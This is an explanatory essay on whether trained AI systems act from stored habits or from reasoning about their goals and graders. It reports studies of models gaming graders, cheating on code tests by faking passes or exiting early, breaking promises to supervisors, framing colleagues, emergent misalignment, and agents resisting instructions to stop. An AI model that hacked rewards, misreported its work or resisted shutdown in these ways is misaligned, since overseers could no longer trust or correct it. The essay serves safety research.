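Let $\epsilon$ be 1/98 and $M$ be 100. An agent that always moves spends an average of 98 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. Each round averages 100 steps and earns $100 - 1 = 99$, or 0.99 per step, the best possible result. An agent that reaches the means and stays there earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

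Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives the means a reward of 5, because being there is a good sign. Under this reward, a full round earns $(5 + 100)/100 = 1.05$ per step, while staying at the means earns 5. An agent that maximises the faulty reward therefore stays at the means forever, where its true reward is −1 per step.

The mistake can be much smaller. Staying at the means becomes the better choice once its faulty reward $x$ satisfies

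$$x > \frac{x + 100}{100}, \qquad \text{that is, when } x > 1.01$$

A reward for the means of about 1% of the reward for the end is enough.

Marklund and colleagues define the confusion more generally as mixing a state's value into its reward:

$$\hat{r} = (1 - \beta)\,r + \beta V$$

Here $r$ is the true reward, $V$ is the value under the best policy, and $\beta$ is the degree of confusion. Marklund and colleagues treat any rescaling of $\hat{r}$ as equivalent, since it leads to the same choices. In the example, reaching the means saves an average wait of 98 steps, each worth 0.99, so its value is about 97 higher than that of the common state. This is almost as high as the end's value, which is about 99 higher than the common state's. Although visiting the means reduces the reward by 1, the agent gets stuck once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.02. They prove that for any fixed degree of confusion,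 however small, the failure occurs if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

The agent misbehaves only because the wait is long. If $\epsilon$ were 1/8, a full round would take 10 steps. Even with the faulty reward of 5 for the means, the round would earn $105/10 = 10.5$ per step, compared with 5 for staying, so the agent would behave correctly. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble where the agent can't often return to the states with high reward but can easily remain in a promising, unrewarding state.

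This confusion can arise when a system learns its reward function from people's choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that can't tell the difference may cook more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream. In a common training method, people compare short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes they judge each clip by its total reward. But people also tend to consider where a clip is leading. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge this way, and each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the method learns the value function and treats it as the reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

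Something like this happened in 2018, when Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a reward learned from people. The agent had to use a ladder to get a key. The learned reward was high when the agent climbed the ladder, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues' other cases are hypothetical. An AI therapist might learn that it is good when a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder resists an urge for a minute. A cured patient needs no more sessions, so the therapist could earn more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise than by moving on to longer ones. Similarly, a system rewarded for steps towards being shut down might keep taking such steps and never shut down.

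*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a possible remedy, which is to assume that people's choices reflect both the rewards in a clip and the value of the state where it ends, and to learn the two separately. But a small remaining error could still cause the failure.

A perfect planner with the faulty reward would also stay at the means, so this failure can occur without a habit or hardened goal in the agent. The confusion between means and end came from the people who supplied the reward or from the method used to interpret their choices. More time to think would not help the agent, whereas in the warehouse the robot could learn from a longer search that the key was useless.

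### Do values grow out of responses?

In *shard theory*, set out in 2022, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope propose that values begin as responses tied to particular contexts. In their example, a baby drinks some juice, and the reward strengthens whatever in the baby's brain led to the drink, such as an impulse to reach for a cup in plain view. Later learning connects this tendency to the child's picture of the world, so the tendency can also favour plans that lead to juice in another room. Turner and Pope call such a context-dependent influence on decisions a *shard*. On their view, a person or an AI system ends up with many shards that compete and combine, instead of a single goal of obtaining reward.

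In the key example's terms, a shard starts as a stored response and becomes a goal when it begins to influence planning. Brown and Young's agents partly fit this picture because they valued several features at once and kept old values alongside new ones. But a model with a few parameters described those preferences well, and Brown and Young did not look for separate shards in the networks.

One difficulty for the theory is explaining which stored responses become values. In the essay *Value Formation*, Thane Ruthenis asks whether the routine for folding a blanket is a value or just a skill, and decides that every such routine is a rudimentary value, though most are too weak to matter. This makes the theory harder to test, because any leftover behaviour can then count as a value. The blocked aisle example offers a stricter standard, under which a routine counts as a goal only if the agent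 finds another way to bring about its result when the routine is blocked.

### When planning takes over

Ruthenis describes how an agent might go from a collection of responses to a few general goals. Training first produces simple rules that work in particular situations. When the world becomes too varied for these rules, training adds a general ability to search for plans. Using this search to pursue the training objective directly would waste what the rules have captured, and the agent may not have a concept of that objective. So the rules direct the search at first, for instance by determining which problems it works on or ruling out certain plans.

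The search then works out what each rule tends to achieve. If two rules both help bring about a further outcome, the agent may adopt that outcome as its goal and stop caring about the rules themselves. Ruthenis calls this "value compilation", although it is the reverse of compilation as defined earlier, because it turns stored responses into goals the agent reasons about.

For example, a man who grew up rich likes expensive cars and silk pillows. On reflection, he concludes that he values status, and happily gives up the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne. The values a person settles on can depend on the order of their experiences. Someone who has only read about spiders may conclude "I like spiders", then move to a country full of them, discover a strong fear, and settle on liking them from a distance. If they had met spiders from the start, they might have formed a more lukewarm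 view.

This account explains how a means could become an end and then give way to a more general end. But it relies on argument and human examples, and several of the steps may not happen. Training might never reward an agent for working out the purpose of its own rules. Ruthenis also acknowledges that some goals, such as a taste in fruit and an opinion about commas, have nothing in common to merge into. And an agent can settle conflicts between its values by weighing them each time, which may be slower but lets it keep them all.

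### Simpler values and the case against them

Richard Ngo's essay *Value systematization* describes a similar process, in which an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. The agent has to balance simplicity against preserving its existing values. Utilitarians, for instance, replace many moral intuitions with the single aim of increasing welfare and accept some conclusions that most people reject.

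An end can also become a means. Someone who values honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying when it seems useful. Ngo uses this example to argue against the hope that an AI system with many shards would be safe because some of those shards were good. Broader values could leave the good shards with almost no influence.

Ngo suggests that an AI system might first learn to value curiosity, access to tools and stocks of resources, because these helped it do well in training, and later combine them into the goal of gaining power. Other combinations would be harmless or good, such as benevolence formed from human morality and cooperation with other AI systems. Values can also become narrower. If a system values resources in general but then trains where money is the only resource, valuing only money earns just as much reward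 as valuing all resources. If valuing money is also simpler, the system may keep that value and lose the broader one.

Ruthenis had proposed an almost identical model but later rejected it, explaining why in a comment on Ngo's essay. If an agent values three things for their own sake, finding a simple principle behind them gives it no reason to value the principle instead. It could use the principle as a shortcut and check from time to time that the shortcut still served the original three. An agent that loved Alice and Bob might work to improve the economy for their benefit, but the economy would remain a means. On this view, people come to value the shortcut itself because they forget what it was for, which an ideal agent would not do.

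Ngo replies that the original values are often too vague to check against. Someone who values honesty and kindness may not have settled what to do when the two conflict, or even what counts as a lie, and a broader value settles such questions. A capable mind would tend to repair parts of its thinking that don't make sense. Ruthenis answers that people with conflicting rules still choose, usually by following whichever rule matters more to them at the time.

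Ruthenis seems right that when values conflict, an agent needs some way to decide between them but doesn't have to replace them with a new value. But the defence of the ideal agent assumes that the agent keeps a record of which goals are means and what each is for, and consults it. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't require such a record. The agent in the mazes had no reason to represent keys as useful only for opening chests as long as every key it found could open one. Ngo accepts that value systematization is very speculative, and thinks AI systems may simplify their values much less than people do.

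## Habit or calculation: what guides a trained language model

A language model that keeps a promise may be repeating a response that training rewarded, doing what its user wants, or doing what it expects its grader to reward. In training, all three usually lead to the same output, because developers write graders to reward what users want. The update depends only on the output and its score, so a model that cares about the user gets the same credit for that output as one that cares about the score.

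Changing the training tasks may not help. In CoinRun, an agent that has only learned to run to the end of the level loses reward when developers move the coin. But a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward scores well however the developers change the tasks.

An experimenter can distinguish the three explanations by changing what the model believes about the grader. This resembles outcome devaluation, which changes the value of an outcome instead of a belief.

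### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, built such a test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A model that has learned which actions score well, without any notion of a grader, doesn't count as reward-seeking.

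The simplest version of the test uses programming style. A Python programmer can build a list with a for-loop or a one-line expression called a comprehension, and neither is more correct. The researchers train one copy of a model to believe that the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops. They train a second copy to believe the reverse, then give both copies the same programming tasks.

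| What guides the model | Grader rewards comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader rewards loops, users prefer comprehensions |
|---|---|---|
| A stored response | Its usual style | Its usual style |
| The user's intent | Loops | Comprehensions |
| The grader | Comprehensions | Loops |

The measure is the difference between the two copies in how often they write comprehensions:

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader for, users against}) - R(\text{grader against, users for})$$

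Here $R$ is the share of programs that use a comprehension. A positive gap means the model's output matches the grader's preference, and a negative gap means it matches the users' preference. A gap near zero is consistent with a stored response, but also with a model that gives both parties equal weight.

To change the beliefs, the researchers fine-tuned each copy on invented news articles, memos and textbooks, about 20 million tokens in all. The documents described what each party preferred, but avoided showing AI models acting on those preferences, so that the model would have no behaviour to imitate. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but a model may disbelieve an odd claim there or recognise it as a test. When the researchers tried prompting GPT-5.5 this way, it treated the contrast between grader and user as a test and wrote in the style that users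 wanted.

The test needs two parties with conflicting preferences because a model can infer one party's wishes from another's. In early trials, the researchers changed only one party's preference at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started writing comprehensions.

They also checked the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one copy to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap always favoured the party that the copy was trained to please.

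### What changed as o3 trained

Højmark and colleagues then tested several checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks and three choices of style, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than early ones did. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, the gap changed little from early to later checkpoints. This counts against the explanation that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents and acting on them.

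Another experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 runs per condition.

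| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model loyal to the leadership would have done the opposite and broken more promises in the second column. Percentage points can understate a shift when a rate is close to 0 or 100%, so the researchers generally compare odds. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one.

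The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it had read any of the documents, so that rate doesn't mean they taught it to lie. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, probably because all of them drew attention to honesty and promises. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary of the work, reports the same contrast between checkpoints in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

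Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to *reward-hack*, that is, to get a high score by cheating, for instance on the tests that check its code. This version's gap on comprehensions averaged 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less for a reward-hacking version of another model, Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned cheating less thoroughly.

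Cheating can itself be a stored response. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped, without considering how anyone will score the result. Such a model would have no reason to change its programming style when its beliefs about the grader change. The 86-point gap therefore suggests that the hacking model had learned something more general than a few tricks.

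These results show that beliefs about the grader affect what the late o3 checkpoint does. They are weaker evidence that it plans, because a stored rule such as "find out what the grader rewards and do that" would produce the same results, just as the robot with a table of values could respond to a cancellation once its state included the order list. Some of the model's written reasoning looks like calculation. In one hand-picked case, a late checkpoint was asked for a random odd number, noticed a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4. But in the team's tests of grader-related behaviour, the two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy a grader in 39–42%, so they sometimes did so without any written reasoning about graders.

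The findings also apply only to programming and similar tasks. The discussion of *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* includes the suggestion that o3 wants to "solve the task" in certain programming contexts and would not pursue reward as such. A simple urge to finish tasks can't explain why broken promises fell to 9% when the grader rewarded honesty. But the tendency could still be confined to situations resembling o3's training, as the suggestion implies.

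### A replication that found no effect

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applies the same method to Olmo 3, an open model from the non-profit institute Ai2. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. Ai2 publishes checkpoints from before and after this stage, so anyone can make the comparison that Højmark and colleagues made inside OpenAI. vigji ran the experiment during a training course and found that reinforcement learning did not make Olmo 3 side more with its grader.

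Perhaps Olmo 3 had too little reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* reports that Ai2 later extended the reinforcement run of the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, by 21 days on 224 processors. That is small next to the runs at leading companies. But *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* found that the extended model remarked that it might be in a test roughly twice as often as the model before the extension, and the extra reinforcement learning was the only difference in their training.

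Olmo may also have had little reason to think about its graders. If a program checks the answer to a sum, the best way to pass is to do the sum. Thinking about the grader helps when the grader has weaknesses or unusual preferences. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a 7-billion-weight version of Olmo learned both to exploit such weaknesses and to misbehave more widely when researchers trained it on exploitable tasks.

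The order of training might matter too. Before reinforcement, Olmo 3 had already trained on demonstrations and on pairs of better and worse answers, which could have made following the user its usual approach. Finally, the invented documents may not have worked as well on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had to change the standard method because their models could recite the new beliefs when asked but often failed to use them in a task. Even after the change, recall stayed low in some tests.

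Nobody has tested these explanations against each other. Together, the two studies show that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader but doesn't always do so.

### Skill, learnability and transfer

Alexander Meinke, one of Højmark's co-authors, offers a simple mathematical account of when it should happen in *Physics of RL*. In each *environment*, meaning one kind of training task with its grader, the model either reasons about the grader or relies on local heuristics that work only there. Its average reward is

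$$J = p\,s_g + (1-p)\,s_\ell$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts in which it reasons about the grader, $s_g$ is the average reward of those attempts, and $s_\ell$ is the average reward of the others. Meinke calls $s_g - s_\ell$ the *skill gap*. If it is positive, reasoning about the grader pays better.

Both skills can improve with practice, and *learnability* is how fast they improve. *Transfer* is how much training in one environment changes the model's behaviour in others. Each skill has its own degree of transfer, as does the tendency to reason about the grader.

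To keep $p$ between 0 and 1, write it as $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Moving $z$ in the direction that raises the reward then gives the update

$$\Delta z = \alpha\,p(1-p)(s_g - s_\ell)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when $p$ is small, since a model that rarely tries a strategy gets little evidence about it. Meanwhile the model keeps practising its heuristics, so the skill gap may close before the strategy has become common.

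Suppose the model initially reasons about the grader in 1% of attempts. These attempts succeed 90% of the time and the others 50%, so the skill gap is 0.4. Let $\alpha$ be 0.1, and suppose each update improves the heuristics enough to close 0.5% of the remaining gap.

With one environment, the first update raises $z$ by only $0.1 \times 0.0099 \times 0.4 \approx 0.0004$, and later updates shrink as the gap narrows. By the time the model has learned heuristics that work as well as reasoning about the grader, it does that reasoning in about 1.1% of attempts.

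Now suppose the model trains on twenty such environments at once. Its tendency to reason about the grader transfers fully between them, but each heuristic is useful only where the model learned it. The tendency gets twenty increases per round instead of one, while each gap closes no faster than before. As $p$ grows, the factor $p(1-p)$ also grows, which makes $p$ grow faster. The model ends up reasoning about the grader in about 98% of attempts.

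The share would rise abruptly, from about 27% with thirteen environments to about 70% with fourteen. If the share started at 0.1% instead of 1%, it would take about 127 environments to pass one half. Meinke's simulations show a similar relationship. The rarer the strategy is at first, the more environments it takes to become dominant, and the boundary is roughly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales.

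The result depends on how well the heuristics transfer between environments. If they also transferred fully, practice in any environment would improve all of them, and the twenty gaps would close twenty times as fast. The final share would then be 1.1%, the same as with one environment. Reasoning about the grader could win even in a single environment if the heuristics improved fourteen times more slowly. It could also win without an initial advantage if the model improved at it quickly enough.

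Some evidence from language models fits the single-environment case. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* trained models on two narrow mathematical problems, scheduling activities and finding the longest increasing sequence, and found that scores often rose because training strengthened superficial heuristics. However, *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* found that reinforcement mostly changed how often a model used each pattern of reasoning, and that each pattern's success rate stayed fairly stable. If heuristics improve as little as those patterns did, skill gaps last longer than in the worked example, and a better strategy needs less variety to win.

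Meinke doesn't claim the model is realistic. It sorts every attempt into one of two kinds and assumes that getting better at a task through heuristics doesn't improve the attempts that involve reasoning about the grader. It also includes no penalty for longer reasoning. A reader of the essay objected that reasoning about the grader might depend on the local skills, in which case developing those skills could take less effort.

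### Measuring which traits spread

To test such an account on a real model, researchers need to measure what makes a trait more common during training. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a framework for this called *Trait Selection Decomposition*. It expresses the pressures on a trait as quantities that researchers can measure and compare, and the team checked it on several training pipelines and models. Such measurements could help test Meinke's hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the worked example, variety would favour reasoning about the grader even if the total number of updates were fixed. Each added environment would leave less practice for each local heuristic, but a strategy that transfers would still benefit from all the environments.

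The best-known decomposition of this sort is the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) discusses. One way to write it is

$$\bar{w}\,(\bar{z}_{\text{new}} - \bar{z}) = \operatorname{Cov}(z, w) + \text{average of } w\,(z_{\text{new}} - z)$$

Here $z$ and $z_{\text{new}}$ are the strengths of a trait before and after an update, and a bar marks an average. For a language model, each response corresponds to an organism, and $w$ is the factor by which an update changes the response's weight. The covariance measures *selection*, the tendency of responses with the trait to gain weight. The last term measures *transmission*, the change in the trait within the same response. If the trait is a feature of the text, such as a mention of the grader, this term is zero because an update does not change a response's text.

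Suppose 10% of responses mention the grader, and 90% of these succeed, compared with 50% of the rest. An update multiplies the weight of successful responses by 1.2 and of failures by 0.8. The average factor is then 1.16 for responses that mention the grader and 1.00 for the others, so the mean factor $\bar{w}$ is 1.016 and the covariance between the factor and the trait is 0.0144. The trait's frequency rises by $0.0144/1.016 \approx 0.014$, from 10% to about 11.4%. The result is the same whether or not mentioning the grader caused the success, so a trait that merely accompanies good answers also spreads.

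*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the Price equation on a model learning to solve school mathematics problems. The traits were features of the model's internal activity, and the researchers kept each response's trait scores fixed so that selection was the only source of change. The equation accurately accounted for the changes over 20 training steps. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it strengthened or weakened, but not reliably with how much. The equation is a form of bookkeeping, as *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* points out, so it must hold for any correctly measured change. Predicting a whole training run also requires knowing how the correlations will change.

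### Strategies that earn the same reward

Variety in training environments can't alone explain why a model would follow its grader instead of its users. Working out what users want is also a general strategy, and it transfers between environments at least as plausibly as reasoning about the grader. Meinke's model omits this strategy, and local heuristics are the only alternative it includes to reasoning about the grader.

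*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, considers what happens when two ways of thinking earn exactly the same reward. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are their probabilities and $A$ is how much better than average they both score, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = A\,(\pi_1 - \pi_2)$$

When a good motive and a bad one work equally well in training, whichever is more common at the start gains on the other for as long as any worse-performing alternative remains. In Geodesic's simulations, models that started with mostly good or mostly bad motives improved at the training task in exactly the same way. They behaved differently only in a new situation, where the bad motive led to failure.

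The outcome changes if the rewards differ even moderately. In another simulation, honest work could solve 80% of the tasks, while cheating always earned full reward. A model that rarely cheated at the start first learned to work honestly. Once it was doing well, only cheating could raise its score further, and with enough additional training it switched to cheating. This is one possible reason why reward-seeking might appear late in a long training run like o3's. It also fits the result on Olmo, if Olmo started with a strong tendency to follow users and its graders offered little extra reward for anything else. The simulation had only one task, so late reward-seeking doesn't require a variety of tasks.

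### Opposite effects of longer training

Longer training appears to have opposite effects in three of the cases covered so far.

| Learner | Feature that changed | Effect of longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Rats with one lever and one food | What the food is worth | Less sensitive |
| Language agents fine-tuned by Liu and colleagues | The user's task | Less sensitive |
| o3 during reinforcement learning | The model's belief about what the grader rewards | More sensitive |

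These findings are compatible because each concerns a different feature. A model could become less sensitive to its instructions and more sensitive to its grader at the same time, as o3 did when it answered 4 to a request for an odd number. But the contrast still needs explaining, because in the first two cases practice weakened the influence of the action's goal.

Varied training is a plausible explanation. Rats that learned two actions for two foods stayed goal-directed, while Liu and colleagues' agents had narrow training. A company training a reasoning model has good reason to use many kinds of task. *OlmoRL / GRPO*, a set of unofficial notes on Olmo 3, describes about 100,000 training prompts from only four domains, so lower variety could also explain the failed replication. But o3's training mix isn't public, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it was more varied.

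The type of training is a less convincing explanation. Liu and colleagues mostly used demonstrations, while o3 learned by reinforcement. But when they trained one agent by reinforcement in the shop, it also became more likely to ignore a change of task.

Variety in training probably matters mainly when the feature in question varies. The food was worth the same throughout the rats' training, so a rat had nothing to gain by checking its value, and Liu and colleagues' agents could usually do without the task description. A model trained under many graders that each reward something slightly different does gain by working out what the current one rewards. If so, training on a thousand kinds of task would do little to make a model attend to its grader if all the graders had identical standards, while a few tasks under graders with conflicting standards might do a lot.

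We can't tell from the existing results which of these accounts is right. Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later points in a single run, so they changed the amount of training but not its variety. Meinke proposes starting with small language models already trained to reason about graders some of the time, measuring the skill gap in each environment, and then training them on one environment or on many. Also comparing uniform with conflicting graders, while holding the total number of updates fixed, would show whether the number of tasks or the differences between graders matters more.

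## The argument that stored habits make AI systems harder to correct and oversee

The case against stored habits in AI systems has five premises:

1. Training rewards a behaviour that is useful for some reason.
2. What the system stores links the behaviour to a cue, not to the reason.
3. In use, the cue sometimes appears without the reason.
4. Changing the system's goal, beliefs or incentives then doesn't change the behaviour.
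5. Some of these cases are serious.

If all five are true, a new instruction or fact may fail to correct a system when the correction matters. This can happen even if the system has no harmful goal. Suppose the dispatcher tells the warehouse robot to stay out of the left corridor because someone is on a ladder there. If the robot turns left out of habit, it endangers that person.

### From a reason to a cue

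Training rewards useful behaviour, but that behaviour may be useful only for raising the score. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute built programming tasks on which a model could cheat by making every comparison come out as true, ending the program before the tests ran, or changing the report to show that the tests had passed. These cheats raised the score in training but help nobody in real use.

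Whether a system stores the reason along with the behaviour depends on its training. Soar's over-general chunks left out conditions that mattered, and the agents that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned used their task description less as training went on. But in the contrastive belief test, the late o3 checkpoint changed its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed, so the behaviour was still connected to a reason. The premise has to be checked for each behaviour and each kind of training.

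The cue will almost certainly appear without the reason at some point, because no training set covers every situation, but how often this happens matters more. Suppose an agent does 100,000 tasks a day, and in one task in 1,000 the cue appears without the reason and someone tries to correct the agent. If the agent ignores the correction in 10% of those cases, it takes ten wrong actions a day. If one wrong action in 1,000 does serious harm, serious harm occurs about once every 100 days. So the argument can hold even if the agent usually accepts correction, provided that some of the wrong actions are much worse than fetching a worthless parcel.

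### Instructions that training overrides

Golechha and colleagues tested directly whether an instruction can stop a rewarded behaviour. In one set of runs, the system prompt (the text a developer places before the task) described the cheats and asked the model not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat under most training settings. The team also trained one model with six versions of the prompt, some encouraging cheating and some discouraging it. The model learned to cheat under all six, and soonest when the prompt asked it to. We should expect models to learn to cheat despite instructions when the grader rewards cheating and never penalises disobedience.

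These runs show that reward can make a model ignore an instruction, but the model could be doing so either out of habit or because it calculates that this will score well.

A model of that calculating kind might be easier to redirect. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* predicts that models motivated to do well in training and tests will adapt to a new grader after very few examples, or even after reading a description they trust. Such a model only has to update its belief about what the grader rewards, and can then work out what to do. A habit doesn't depend on that belief, so the description alone wouldn't change it.

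Evidence from earlier experiments is mixed. Liu and colleagues' agents usually followed a new task, but an added instruction helped only two of the four models in Ye's test. Models resist correction to different degrees, even when they look similar from outside.

### What later training leaves in place

Developers can also correct a model by training it further. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study of how well this works. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning to train it on some of Anthropic's own programming tasks, where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests, for example by cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage. Researchers call this spread *emergent misalignment*.

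The team gave the model ordinary safety training based on chat-style requests. The model then behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training worked better.

One explanation is that the correction also depended on a cue. Chat training rewarded good behaviour in conversations and may have left behaviour in other settings largely unchanged. Brown and Young's agents similarly kept their preference for red. But misbehaviour that spreads to new kinds of situations doesn't much resemble a fixed response to a familiar cue. The model may have learned something more general, such as a different representation of what sort of assistant it is. The study is therefore stronger evidence that misbehaviour can survive later training than that habits in particular can.

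Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce the spread with open models. The models that learned to cheat did so consistently, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. Among the runs that taught the cheats only through invented documents, a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo had the worst result. It was willing to frame a colleague in 65% of responses to one test, but its rate on three other tests was between 2.5% and 5.5%. In a second run with the same settings, the rate on the framing test was 39%. Reading the documents also raised the misbehaviour of two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, so the reward for cheating can't explain all of the misbehaviour.

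The team suggests that three cheats were too few, because a model can memorise them and training may then not change it more broadly. However, other researchers have since trained models on programming tasks with a much wider range of cheats and found almost no misbehaviour beyond the cheating. Neither group added chat training after reinforcement learning, so the evidence that misbehaviour partly survives chat training still comes only from Anthropic's models.

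An agent's own notes can also preserve a behaviour. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave an agent a written description of itself as careful and aware of uncertainty, then replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers. While the agent used the new description, it could save memories of users who preferred speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. A second model scored how strongly the agent's answers showed the quick style. The score was 2.0 with the original description, 7.0 with the new one and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two-thirds of the change remained:

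$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

The experiment used five tasks and one family of models. The agent also had a sensible reason to keep answering quickly, since its memory recorded that users liked quick answers. This is closer to planning from outdated information than to a habit, and clearing the relevant memories might fix the behaviour.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers can instead try to change which cue a bad behaviour depends on. In *inoculation prompting*, they train the model with a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour or says it is acceptable, then remove the prompt when people use the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this prevented the wider misbehaviour, though the model still learned to cheat.

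Part of the explanation may be that the prompt leaves training with less to change. Suppose a demonstration contains a piece of bad advice that the model would normally give with probability 0.01. The loss on that answer is $-\log 0.01 \approx 4.6$. If a prompt asking for bad advice raises the probability to 0.5, the loss is only about 0.7, so there is less pressure to make bad advice more likely in general. This fits a finding that *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) credits to Wichers and colleagues, that prompts which bring out the unwanted behaviour more strongly also tend to inoculate better. *Inoculation Adapters* also tested prompts meant to bring out the behaviour and found that many failed to do so at all, perhaps because the model refused harmful requests.

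Inoculation doesn't delete the stored response, and a similar prompt can bring it back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues that calls this *conditional misalignment*, and reproduces it with a different method. The researchers invented a word for a quarantined setting and included it in the prompts while training a model on risky advice. They then tested prompts that left out the word but resembled the training prompt, such as "You are an AI assistant in quarantine mode." All of these prompts raised the rate of misaligned answers. They had made no difference before the training on risky advice, so that training must have linked them to misalignment.

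The dangerous prompts may also be hard to recognise by reading them. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared a model's internal activity just before it answered with its activity under the training prompt. The more similar the two were, the more of the suppressed behaviour came back, and this similarity predicted the return better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The result is a correlation from one family of models and two behaviours, so it doesn't show that similar activity causes the behaviour to return.

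If every training example carries the inoculation prompt, wanted behaviours can also become linked to it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) therefore keeps ordinary prompts on examples known to be free of the unwanted trait, and repeats those examples to raise their share of training from 5% to 25%. Learning from the contrast between the two kinds of example narrows the range of prompts that trigger the unwanted trait and helps preserve the wanted behaviours.

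The label used in the prompt can still act as a trigger. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that when a user typed the label, models trained with the stratified method gave misaligned answers 12 to 32% of the time. The paper's own method replaces the label with a trained token that users can't type, which lowered the rate to 8% or less. However, Olmo models trained this way showed the wanted trait in only 15 to 49% of answers, compared with about 50% under the stratified method. Models trained with a third method, which tries to delete the bad trait instead of hiding it, showed less of that trait without a trigger but also lost more of the wanted trait in two of the three model families.

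Golechha and colleagues got even less encouraging results with inoculation. In two of their tests, misbehaviour was highest in the runs with inoculation prompts. They describe these results as less clear than Anthropic's. They used only one model, and a training setting that they later suspected had reduced misbehaviour overall.

### Agents that keep working when told to stop

Some AI agents have continued a task after being told to stop, or interfered with the mechanism that would have stopped them. This can look like self-preservation, but it could also be overlearned task completion, since training rewards an agent for finishing and may rarely include cases where the right response is to stop partway. The agent might also have misread the instruction or ranked its original task above it.

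These explanations call for different remedies. Anthropic similarly argues that, for harmful actions in general, a model that misses the harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises it and acts anyway. To tell the two apart, Anthropic looks at what the model seemed to believe, what else it could have done, and how its behaviour changed when the scenario did. It also reads the model's written reasoning, but treats it with caution.

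For an instruction to stop, three changes to the scenario would be informative.

| What keeps the agent working | Stopping ends the task, but the agent moves on to other work | The task is finished, but stopping switches the agent off | The agent's usual next step fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal of staying switched on | Stops | Resists | Tries another way to stay on |
| A goal of finishing the task | Keeps working | Stops | Finds another way to finish |
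| A habit of taking the next step | Keeps working | Stops | Repeats the step or gets stuck |
| A misread instruction | Keeps working until the instruction is clearer | Depends on how it reads the instruction | Finds another way to finish |

An agent that aims to finish a task may resist being switched off because that would stop it from finishing. This resistance should end once the task is done, which is why the third column matters. The tests also assume that the agent believes what the experimenter tells it.

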